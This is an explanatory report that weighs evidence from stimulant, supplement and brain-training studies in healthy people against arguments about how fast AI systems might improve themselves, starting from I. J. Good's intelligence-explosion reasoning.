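# What failed attempts at human cognitive enhancement suggest about the pace of AI self-improvement

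## What is being compared, and in what units

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental ability above its normal level. Researchers have tried for decades to do this with drugs, training, schooling, nutrition, brain stimulation and genetic selection. In healthy, well-nourished adults, the gains have mostly been small, narrow or short-lived. AI systems have become much more capable within a few years, and the companies that make them now use them to help build the next ones.

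If intelligent humans have barely raised their own intelligence, should we expect AI to raise its own quickly? Some people take the human record as a reason for doubt. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who doubts that programs will go on designing better versions of themselves, partly because people have never managed it. Others reply that people never had access to the parts that matter. To weigh these views, we need to know what limited each human method and whether the same limit applies to a machine.

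### Good's argument

The expectation of rapid self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build a machine with the intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

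The better-known version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The key paragraph, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reprints, comes down to four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
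3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are fairly safe. If humans could design the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But step 4 assumes that each gain makes the next one easier. For one better machine to lead to an explosion, the designer's ability has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next design, and the first three steps don't guarantee that.

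The philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, also describes how the thesis could fail. Suppose improvement grows only with the base-10 logarithm of the effort spent on it. Then 1,000 units of thinking produce 3 units of improvement. If the machine adds those 3 units to the next round's effort, the improvement rises only to 3.001 units.

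Economists have reached a similar view by another route. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if there is a bottleneck, a scarce input or fixed constraint that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. They also derive a mathematical condition for acceleration, which depends on how strongly each gain contributes to the next.

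### IQ, general intelligence and effect sizes

An IQ test is a collection of short tasks, such as defining words, continuing number series and completing visual patterns. Test makers scale the total score so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. One IQ point is one fifteenth of a standard deviation. The scale only places people relative to each other. It has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

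People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical factor behind this pattern is called general intelligence, or *g*. Psychologists infer it from the correlations among many tests, since no single task measures it directly. A full IQ score estimates *g* reasonably well because it averages over many tasks, which partly cancels out the peculiarities of each.

Most enhancement studies give a treated group and an untreated group a few tasks rather than a full IQ test, and report the standardized mean difference (SMD). The SMD is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different measures, such as words recalled and milliseconds of reaction time, on a common scale.

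Suppose a drug raises scores on a memory task by 0.12 standard deviations. On an IQ test, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a gain of that size would be 1.8 points. If scores are normally distributed, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. A randomly chosen person who took the drug would outscore a randomly chosen person who did not about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the drug had no effect.

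Even this conversion can overstate the gain. The standard deviation in an SMD usually comes from the people in the study, and university volunteers tend to vary less than the general population. If their IQs had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 15, an SMD of 0.12 would equal only 1.2 points.

The larger problem is that performance on any one task, including this memory task, depends partly on *g* and partly on things specific to that task. Suppose the memory task has a correlation of 0.6 with *g*. If the drug worked entirely by raising *g*, then *g* would have to rise by 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 0.2 standard deviations, and scores on other tasks would rise too. A reasoning test with a correlation of 0.5 with *g* should gain about 0.10. But the drug might instead keep people alert through a dull exercise, or help only with memorizing lists. Then the memory score would still rise by 0.12,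 but the other scores and *g* would not change. Only a study that uses many different tasks can distinguish the two cases, so a gain on one task does not show a gain in general intelligence.

AI researchers use other units. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can reliably complete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the time horizon was about four minutes for its best model of March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The research group Epoch AI instead publishes a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the two most recent years it covers as over the two before.

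None of these measures can be converted into IQ points, partly because an IQ, unlike a time horizon, cannot meaningfully double. The gains can still be compared by how far they spread beyond the task at hand, how long they last, and whether they make further gains easier to get.

### Three things people call improvement

Discussions of both humans and machines tend to run together a higher score, a higher ability, and a higher ability to produce further improvements.

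A test score can rise without much else changing. People do better on a test the second time they take it, and AI developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble those in a benchmark (a standard test for AI). Salvaggio (2026) raises a subtler version of this worry in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Many benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, and developers now train models specifically to produce checkable answers. The resulting gains are real, particularly in coding and mathematics, but they do not show that the models have improved equally at work that no program can grade.

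An ability is more than a score because it should show up on tasks that the person or system has not practiced, and for Good's argument it also has to last. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the field from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, usefully separates lasting improvements from temporary ones. A model that spends more computing time on a question may give a better answer, but the next user gets the same model as before. A pill that sharpens attention for an afternoon likewise produces no lasting gain in ability.

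Good's step 4 requires the ability to produce further improvements, which is the hardest of the three to observe. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, illustrates it with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. If the agent fixes more bugs than it used to, its ability has increased. It has become better at improving itself if, after changing its own tools, instructions and working methods, it makes the next round of such changes more efficiently.

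Human studies measure scores and, in the better cases, abilities. A drug trial would not normally check whether its volunteers had become better at inventing drugs. Humanity as a whole has clearly become better at making discoveries, but science can advance a great deal without any change in scientists' brains. Foresight Institute's *singularity part 5* separates the IQ of individuals from the growing knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community, and attributes much of the confusion about runaway self-improvement to conflating the two.

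The same separation may appear in AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy. A system could steadily improve at narrow tasks, and even speed up its own development somewhat, without improving as much at everything else.

### Weights, architecture and compute

A modern AI language model is a program that converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and predicts what text comes next. Three things largely determine how well it predicts, and each has a rough human counterpart.

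A model's **weights** are the numbers that store what it learns in training. A large model has many billions of them. To train the model, a computer runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The nearest human counterparts are the connections between neurons, which learning strengthens or weakens.

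The **architecture** is how a model's parts are arranged and connected. Engineers choose it before training, and a major change usually means training new weights from scratch. Today's leading models all use the Transformer architecture. The human counterpart is the brain design that people inherit through their genes and cannot replace as adults.

**Compute** is the quantity of calculation available to train models, run them or experiment on them. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. The closest human equivalent is the size of the brain and its energy supply. The skull limits the brain's size, and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. A company can buy or rent more compute as long as chips and electricity are available.

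People have always been able to change the first of these in themselves by learning, but have had very little influence over the other two. Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion centers on this limit. Agriculture, science and computers each produced large gains, which people used to expand farming, do more science and build more computers. They could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth should be steeper than anything in human history.

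This is a serious argument, but an engineer can have access to a part without knowing how to improve it. Engineers can read every weight in a model but, for most purposes, have no idea which ones to change by hand, which is why developers rely on training. Some of the counterparts also match only loosely. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly and run thousands of copies at once, and nothing in human biology corresponds to that.

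### What "self-improvement" means today

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains in ability help produce further gains. Yudkowsky popularized the term, and people have since used it for different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* applies it to a system that improves its own architecture, training or code and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute reserves it for a process that needs no human intervention. Anthropic uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously, and says "We are not there yet."

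AI companies' current work is closer to ordinary research with a lot of machine help. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Eventually the company trains a new model with new weights, but the model that helped does not become any smarter. The new model then helps develop the next one.

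Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as a whole. That share was under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. These ratings warrant some caution because Claude models produced them, using about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records.

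According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and most of AI's share to its help for human researchers.

A few experiments, which are a sideline for now, come closer to a system rewriting itself. 虎嗅网 describes one in which a mid-sized model edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. The same procedure either failed to improve smaller models or damaged them.

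Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the answer affects the comparison with people. A person who takes a stimulant or plays a memory game is trying to upgrade a brain that is already running. AI development mostly builds a new system instead of changing the running one. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* also rejects the older picture of a single intelligence that improves itself. The nearest human equivalent would be a scientific community that could design the brains of its next generation, and none has ever existed. The human record therefore offers direct evidence about upgrading an existing brain, but much less about designing a new one.

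## Stimulants and other drugs in healthy people

Most research on drugs for healthy minds concerns three stimulants. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy. In the United States they prescribe d-amphetamine for both. Students and office workers also take these drugs without a diagnosis, hoping to think better or work longer. The experiments suggest that the drugs do more to help people work longer than to help them think better.

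### What single doses do in rested adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies, with a separate meta-analysis for each drug. Each study compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived, most of them in their twenties. The volunteers then took tests of skills such as recalling words, switching between tasks, staying alert and holding back an automatic response.

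Modafinil raised scores by a standardized mean difference of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.21. Methylphenidate raised them by 0.21, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.32. These would be gains of about 2 and 3 points on an IQ test, though it is generous to treat them as IQ gains.

The estimate for d-amphetamine was also 0.21, but its interval ran from −0.06 to 0.47. Only 10 studies contributed, and their results varied widely, so the true effect could be zero or twice the effect of methylphenidate. These results don't support Roberts and colleagues' conclusion that d-amphetamine does not improve cognition and that researchers can probably stop investigating it. The evidence on modafinil is firmer. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is reliably smaller than some threshold, put its overall effect below 0.2, though only just.

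If anything, these averages are too high. Another 22 published papers lacked the figures needed for the calculation, and many of them reported no effect.

Kredlow and colleagues (2019) reached almost the same answer for modafinil in *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*. They pooled 19 trials of single doses and found a gain of 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.15. Doses of 200 mg worked no better than 100 mg. The agreement between the two teams is not independent confirmation, because they drew on much of the same literature.

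Methylphenidate's small gains probably don't reflect a small rise in general intelligence (*g*). Roberts and colleagues found gains of 0.43 in recall, 0.42 in sustained attention and 0.27 in inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response), but almost none in task switching (0.02), selective attention (0.03) or updating the contents of working memory (0.06). A drug that raised *g* should improve all of these to some extent. Modafinil's effects were more even, and neither team found reliable differences between types of test. Either a tiny rise in *g* or slightly greater alertness would produce that pattern. Pooled results from full IQ tests would help to tell the two apart, but neither team produced them.

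### Correcting for missing studies

Journals have tended to publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, tried to measure how much this "publication bias" had inflated the evidence. Their meta-analysis covered 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants. They accepted only double-blind trials, in which neither volunteers nor experimenters know who has taken the drug, and asked other researchers for unpublished data.

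They then applied a correction called trim and fill. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter on both sides of the true value. If the low results are missing, researchers probably found some but didn't publish them. Trim and fill removes the most extreme high results, estimates the center of the rest, and then adds an imaginary low result to mirror each high one it removed.

| Ability | Estimated gain | 95% interval | Gain after correction |
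|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory control | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Working memory | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Memory within 30 minutes | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Memory after an hour to a week | 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.63 | 0.26 |

The correction left the estimate for inhibitory control unchanged but reduced the estimates for memory by 40% or more. Delayed memory still shows the largest gain, at 0.26 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 60th. But the six largest effects all came from one laboratory, which studied only men, gave them low doses, and often tested them days later. Low doses may help people retain what they have learned, in which case the correction is too large, but we can't tell from the pooled data.

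The result also depends on which studies are pooled. Ten of the 11 delayed-memory studies used amphetamine, but when Roberts and colleagues pooled three studies of recall under d-amphetamine, they found a slight, nonsignificant loss of 0.10.

### Harder work, worse method

Laboratory tests of memory and attention are short and fairly simple. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) wanted a task closer to demanding everyday work, so *Not so smart?* used the knapsack problem. Participants see a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and try to find the combination with the highest total value that stays within the knapsack's weight limit.

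An obvious method, starting with the items that offer the most value per kilogram, often fails. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are one of 6 kg worth $9 and two of 5 kg worth $7 each. The 6 kg item offers the most per kilogram, but nothing else fits with it, so the total is $9. The other two together are worth $14. Trying combinations at random is also a poor strategy, since 12 items have 4,096 possible combinations.

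The experiment went as follows:

1. Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions, at least a week apart.
2. At each session they swallowed one of four identical-looking capsules, which held 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Everyone took all four over the course of the study, in varying order. This is called a crossover design, and it lets researchers compare each person with themselves.
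3. After 90 minutes they worked on eight knapsack problems of 10 or 12 items, twice each, with a limit of four minutes per attempt. The software displayed the running totals and recorded every item that went in or out.

Participants found the best solution in about half of their attempts, and the drugs made no significant difference. The average value of the knapsacks was very slightly lower on the drugs. But participants put in much more effort, making about seven more moves per problem on d-amphetamine and six more on methylphenidate. On methylphenidate they also took around 50% longer, according to a summary by the University of Cambridge. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant.

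Bowman and colleagues then calculated the average value gained per move, which they treat as the quality of effort. It fell significantly with all three drugs. Part of this decline follows automatically from people making more moves, because extra moves that end with the same knapsack lower the average. The first full knapsack that people put together is better evidence that their method got worse. It had fewer items in common with the best solution when they were on a drug, which suggests that they started from a more random selection.

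The people who did best on the placebo declined the most. On methylphenidate, those in the top quarter for value per move often fell to the bottom quarter. Some of this drop would happen without any drug, because people who come top once have usually had some luck. Bowman and colleagues reject this explanation because they randomized the order of the sessions, but randomizing the order does not remove luck from the ranking. Still, luck alone would bring the best performers back toward the average, and these people tended to end up below it. The reversal is probably real, though with 40 participants its size is uncertain.

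The volunteers also completed four tasks from a widely used set of cognitive tests. The drugs' effects on those tasks did not predict their effects on the knapsack problem, so standard tests would not have revealed how the drugs affected performance on it.

### Chess, and the best case for drugs

A chess study provides better evidence for enhancement. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017), 39 male players took each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. They played 3,059 15-minute games against a computer program set to match their strength.

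All three drugs made the players think for longer, and they lost more games by running out of time. The drugs did not improve results over all the games, but when the researchers left out the games lost on time, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the society whose journal published the trial, compares this gain to having the white pieces in every game, which gives about a 5% better chance of winning. A gain of that size would move a player from roughly number 5,000 in the world to number 3,500.

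Leaving out the games lost on time is debatable, because the drugs caused many of those losses. Players may run out of time in the hardest positions, so removing these games could make the remaining results look better than they should. The finding is still plausible, because longer thought helps in chess, and the extra time might well have helped under a slower clock. However, Inverse's *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs* reports that the researchers did not think the drugs had improved the quality of thinking per unit of time.

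This is the difference between more effort and more ability. People who make more effort work longer or give up less easily, while people with more ability get further with the same effort or solve problems that were previously out of reach. Both can raise a score. Extra effort helps in chess as long as there is time for it, but it did not help with the knapsack problem, because people needed a better method and the drugs did not supply one.

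An evening of extra persistence may still help someone who has to learn dull material by tomorrow, and the gains in recall and sustained attention also suggest a short-term benefit. But the benefit probably ends when the drug wears off, and nobody has shown that it builds up. Roberts and colleagues could pool only single-dose studies, and Ilieva and colleagues found just one eligible study that gave the drug repeatedly, so the effects of months of use on healthy people's abilities are largely unknown.

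### An experiment with exams

Between 10% and 20% of students use some kind of drug to do better in exams, according to surveys cited in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025). The paper's experiment, at Maastricht University, was the first to test whether methylphenidate improves exam performance.

The study randomly assigned 75 healthy students to three groups. On the first day, everyone had 35 minutes to study four short texts on subjects such as Norse settlements and the effect of alcohol on sleep. A day later, they took a 60-question exam worth 72 points. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos.

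The placebo group averaged 37.8 points. Students who took the drug before studying averaged 39.4, and those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Sambeth and colleagues say the result should discourage students from using the drug.

The title of their paper overstates the findings, because groups of about 25 can detect only large effects. The 95% intervals for the SMD, calculated from the averages and standard errors in the paper, run from about −0.2 to 0.9 for the exam-day dose and from about −0.4 to 0.7 for the dose before studying. A gain of a full standard deviation is therefore unlikely, but the experiment cannot rule out a gain of 0.5, or of 0.21, the average for methylphenidate in the meta-analysis.

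If the true effect were 0.21, an experiment with 25 people per group would have about an 11% chance of finding a significant difference. Researchers would need roughly 350 people per group to raise that chance to 80%. Single trials in this field are often too small to distinguish a small benefit from none, so the pooled estimates carry more weight.

The experiment also didn't test long study sessions, where a stimulant seems most likely to help. Students who take one before an exam often want to study for many hours, and reading for 35 minutes takes little persistence.

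### Arousal, reward and dopamine

Brain scans help explain why people on stimulants try harder without thinking better. Nerve cells communicate partly by releasing chemicals such as dopamine, which is involved in motivation and reward, and norepinephrine, which is involved in wakefulness. The cells normally pump these chemicals back in, but methylphenidate blocks the pumps, so more of each remains active between the cells.

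Many researchers assumed that stimulants improved attention by acting on the brain networks that direct it. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, using brain scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

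The children on stimulants differed most in regions whose connectivity reflects how awake a person is, and next in networks that help the brain judge whether a task is worth the effort. The attention networks did not differ significantly, although the sample was large enough to detect quite small differences. The pattern resembled that of children who slept longer, and children who slept too little but had taken a stimulant had connectivity much like that of well-rested children.

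School grades and test scores followed a similar pattern. When they took a stimulant, children with ADHD performed better and children who slept too little got better grades. Well-rested children without ADHD reacted faster on a stimulant but did not otherwise do better.

The data on these children were observational. Doctors had prescribed the drugs for a reason, and parents estimated how long their children slept. Kay and colleagues therefore gave 40 mg of methylphenidate to five healthy adults and scanned each of them for about three hours in total, on and off the drug. The same networks changed in the adults. Five people are very few, but the long scans and the comparison within each person make the result more convincing than one would expect from such a small sample.

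Kay and colleagues conclude that stimulants make people more alert and make dull tasks feel more worthwhile. Ilieva and colleagues had already suggested that healthy users may take them more for energy and motivation than for cognition. *Doping in chess* (2026), a German review, likewise attributes the improvements in memory mainly to better concentration. If so, even the most promising results in the meta-analyses may come more from effort than from ability.

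The effect of dopamine might explain why some people get worse, which motivation does not. The relation between dopamine and performance seems to follow an inverted U, in which both too little and too much do harm. *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* describes animal studies in which researchers impaired working memory both by blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, and by stimulating it too strongly.

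A made-up example shows what such a curve implies. Suppose a person's score falls by the square of the distance between their dopamine level and the ideal level, and a pill raises dopamine by one unit:

- Someone two units below the ideal starts with a penalty of 4 points. The pill reduces the penalty to 1, a gain of 3.
- Someone half a unit below ends up half a unit above, with no change in score.
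- Someone already at the ideal level loses 1 point.

The average gain for the three people is less than 1 point, and the one with the best starting level gets worse. If evolution has put most people near the top of the curve, as a later section discusses, we should expect a small average effect and some losses among strong performers.

Some evidence for this comes from people with different variants of a gene that affects how quickly the prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine. According to *Dopamine, cognitive function, and gamma oscillations*, amphetamine made prefrontal activity during a memory task clearer in people whose variant leaves them with less dopamine, and noisier in people whose variant leaves them with more.

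However, the curve is an approximation. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* cites a rat experiment in which blocking the receptors in the prefrontal cortex alone did not impair working memory, and argues that different mental functions follow different curves. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* calls for larger samples because two of the human scanning studies behind the idea were small.

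The knapsack experiment also fits the curve less neatly than it first appears to. Bowman and colleagues found that people whose quality of effort held up relatively well on either methylphenidate or d-amphetamine tended to do relatively badly on the other. Both drugs raise dopamine, so the same people should benefit from each if dopamine level alone determined who gains and who loses. Dopamine level is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it.

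### Larger effects in tired people

Drugs do much more for people who have gone without sleep. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven randomized trials of caffeine in military personnel, including US Navy SEAL trainees who had been awake for about 72 hours. Caffeine improved performance compared with a placebo, with effect sizes of 0.73 for vigilance and reactions, 0.54 for complex thinking and 0.45 for military tasks. These effects are two to seven times as large as the averages for modafinil and methylphenidate in rested adults.

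The comparison is rough because the drugs and tasks differ. The caffeine trials were also small, and Wang and colleagues had some concerns about bias in five of the seven and serious concerns about a sixth. Two of the trials each list 20 Special Forces men with the same average age and dosing schedule, so they may well describe the same people. But all three estimates are clearly above zero, and their direction matches what Kay and colleagues found in children who slept too little.

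Most of this gain is the recovery of some of the performance lost to tiredness, and a rested person has little to recover. In one of the trials, caffeine kept vigilance close to its level after normal sleep. In another, it restored the speed at which soldiers hit their targets but did not improve their precision. Restoring normal performance may be useful to a soldier or a surgeon on a night shift, but it is not cognitive enhancement by the definition used in this report.

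*Sleep deprivation* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 400 mg of modafinil reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. But it warns that repeated doses may not prevent further deterioration and may leave people overconfident about how well they are thinking.

### Creatine and carnosine

Recent trials have tested substances other than stimulants. The most popular candidate is creatine, a supplement that many athletes take. Cells use creatine to replenish their energy supply quickly, and the brain needs a lot of energy, so a benefit is plausible.

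So far, the evidence that creatine improves cognition in rested people is weak. *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 16 trials with 492 adults, which found a gain of 0.31 in memory and faster processing, but no significant effect on overall cognition. The benefits were clearest in people who already had health problems. In a commentary on *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults*, Citherlet (2026) found a statistical error in the meta-analysis. Some trials gave the same people several memory tests, at least seven in one case, and the meta-analysis counted each test as if it came from different people. This makes its estimates look more precise than they are.

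*Creatine and cognitive function* (2026), a critical review, adds that researchers often combine young adults, older people, vegetarians, patients and sleep-deprived volunteers, and group quite different mental skills under one heading. An average across such groups is weak evidence of what creatine would do for a healthy, rested adult.

Creatine looks more promising when people are short of sleep. In *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance* (Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues, 2026), 29 healthy people stayed awake for 21 hours and took either a placebo or a single dose of creatine, at 0.2 grams per kilogram of body weight (14 grams for a 70 kg person). Their performance deteriorated less with creatine. Like caffeine, creatine seems to help most when the brain is already under strain.

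There is even less evidence for carnosine, another supplement. In *Carnosine supplementation improves cognitive outcomes in younger participants of the NEAT trial*, O'Toole, Amraotkar and colleagues (2025) report a cognitive benefit in the younger participants of a trial that had a different main purpose. They chose to analyze cognition after the fact, and chance often produces an apparent benefit in one age group. The result would need to be tested in a separate trial before anyone could rely on it.

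## Cognitive training and the limits of transfer

A stimulant wears off within a day, but practice leaves lasting changes in the connections between neurons. If an exercise could strengthen a general ability this way, the gain might last and also spread to unpracticed tasks. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the trained one near transfer, and improvement on quite different tasks far transfer. Near transfer is common, but psychologists dispute whether training produces far transfer, which an exercise would have to do to show that it raises intelligence.

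Most researchers have tried to produce transfer by training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, as when adding 47 and 38 without paper. People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. One possible reason is that hard problems have more parts than most people can keep in mind at once. If so, enlarging working memory should improve reasoning.

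### Dual n-back

The best-known exercise is a computer game called dual n-back. *How to build better memory training games* gives the basic rule of n-back: the player follows a stream of items and reports whether each one matches the item *n* steps earlier. The dual version has two streams. Every few seconds a square lights up somewhere on a grid while a voice speaks a letter. The player presses one key if the square is where it was *n* turns ago and another key if the letter is the same as it was *n* turns ago. With *n* set to 2, a game might begin like this:

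| Turn | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | K | None |
| 2 | Bottom right | T | None |
| 3 | Top left | R | Position key (matches turn 1) |
| 4 | Middle left | T | Letter key (matches turn 2) |
| 5 | Top left | R | Both keys (both match turn 3) |
| 6 | Top left | R | None |

Turn 6 can mislead the player because it repeats turn 5, but the player has to compare it with turn 4. On every turn the player must add a new pair to memory and drop the oldest. The program raises *n* when the player does well and lowers it when the player struggles, so the game never becomes easy.

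### The 2008 result

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that this game improved reasoning. The volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, according to a summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Most of them took a reasoning test before and after training that involved completing visual patterns. The trained groups improved more than the control groups, and training explained 7% of the variance in reasoning scores. In a simple comparison of two groups of equal size, that would be a gap of about half a standard deviation, or 8 IQ points.

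People had raised their scores on reasoning tests before by practicing the tests themselves, but dual n-back looks nothing like a pattern test. The gains also grew with the number of days of training. An ability that helps people learn and keeps growing with practice would be the closest thing in a single human brain to the compounding in Good's argument. In the University of Michigan press release *Brain-training to improve memory boosts fluid intelligence* (2008), two of the researchers called the findings potentially "highly relevant to applications in education".

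The weak point was the passive control groups, which took the tests twice and did nothing in between. Someone who has spent weeks on a brain-training game may expect to do better on the second test, and so try harder than someone who has done nothing. A passive control group cannot reveal this placebo effect, so researchers use active control groups, whose members spend the same time on another engaging and demanding activity and should have similar expectations.

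### Replications with active controls

*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes an experiment in which one group of young adults completed 20 sessions of dual n-back, another completed 20 sessions of an attention-tracking exercise, and a third did no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own exercise and were still better at it six months later. But neither improved more than the untrained group on tests of fluid intelligence, processing speed, reading or other kinds of working memory.

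The untrained group helps to address the concern that the other activity also made people more intelligent, which would hide a real gain when the two trained groups were compared. If it had, both trained groups would have outperformed the untrained group, and they did not.

*Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) reported a similar result in 57 people aged 30 to 60. Five weeks of dual n-back training produced no detectable improvement in working memory, processing speed or fluid intelligence compared with a processing speed exercise. A trial this small could easily miss a small benefit, so it adds little evidence by itself.

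Jaeggi and others pooled the n-back trials in 2015 and found a gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that the gain disappeared in trials with active controls.

### How small studies produced large effects

Publication bias, which inflated some estimates for stimulants, also affected research on training. The typical training study had about 20 people per group. With groups that small, a difference in final scores has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations, nearly 10 IQ points, to be statistically significant.

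Suppose a training program does nothing and 40 teams each test it in a small study. By chance, about one team will find a significant benefit, and it will look large. If only that team publishes, the program will seem to work very well. Even if the true effect is 0.30 standard deviations, small studies that reach significance must overstate it by a factor of two or more. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 175 people per group, and almost no training study has had that many.

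### The evidence from 332 samples

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, tried to correct for both problems at once. Their second-order meta-analysis, which pooled the results of other meta-analyses, covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. The method tests whether the averages from different meta-analyses, such as those for children and adults, differ by more than chance. If they don't, there is little reason to think training works better for one group than another.

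The analysis used three main models. The first two cover working-memory training in children, adults and older adults. The third adds video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise.

| Model | Samples | Gain, all studies | Gain, active controls only | Gain, active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working-memory training, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
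| 2. Working-memory training, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. All types of training, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after the researchers excluded studies with weak controls and corrected for publication bias. It was largest in typically developing children, at 0.49, and much smaller in adults, at 0.14. Far transfer almost vanished after the exclusions, and the correction for publication bias removed the rest. Differences in far transfer between populations and types of training were no larger than chance would explain.

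The main correction for publication bias relies on small studies being affected most. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.30 report an average gain of 0.30, and those with a standard error of 0.15 report a gain of 0.15. A straight line through these points reaches zero gain at a standard error of zero, so a perfectly precise study should find no gain.

This correction deserves some suspicion because, when it showed no clear effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the available estimate closest to zero, which biases the result toward the answer they reached. They concede that the choice is partly arbitrary, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Without any correction for publication bias, the average gain in studies with active controls is still only 0.04, or 0.6 of an IQ point. When they pooled all of these samples in a single analysis, the 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.07,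 or at most about one IQ point.

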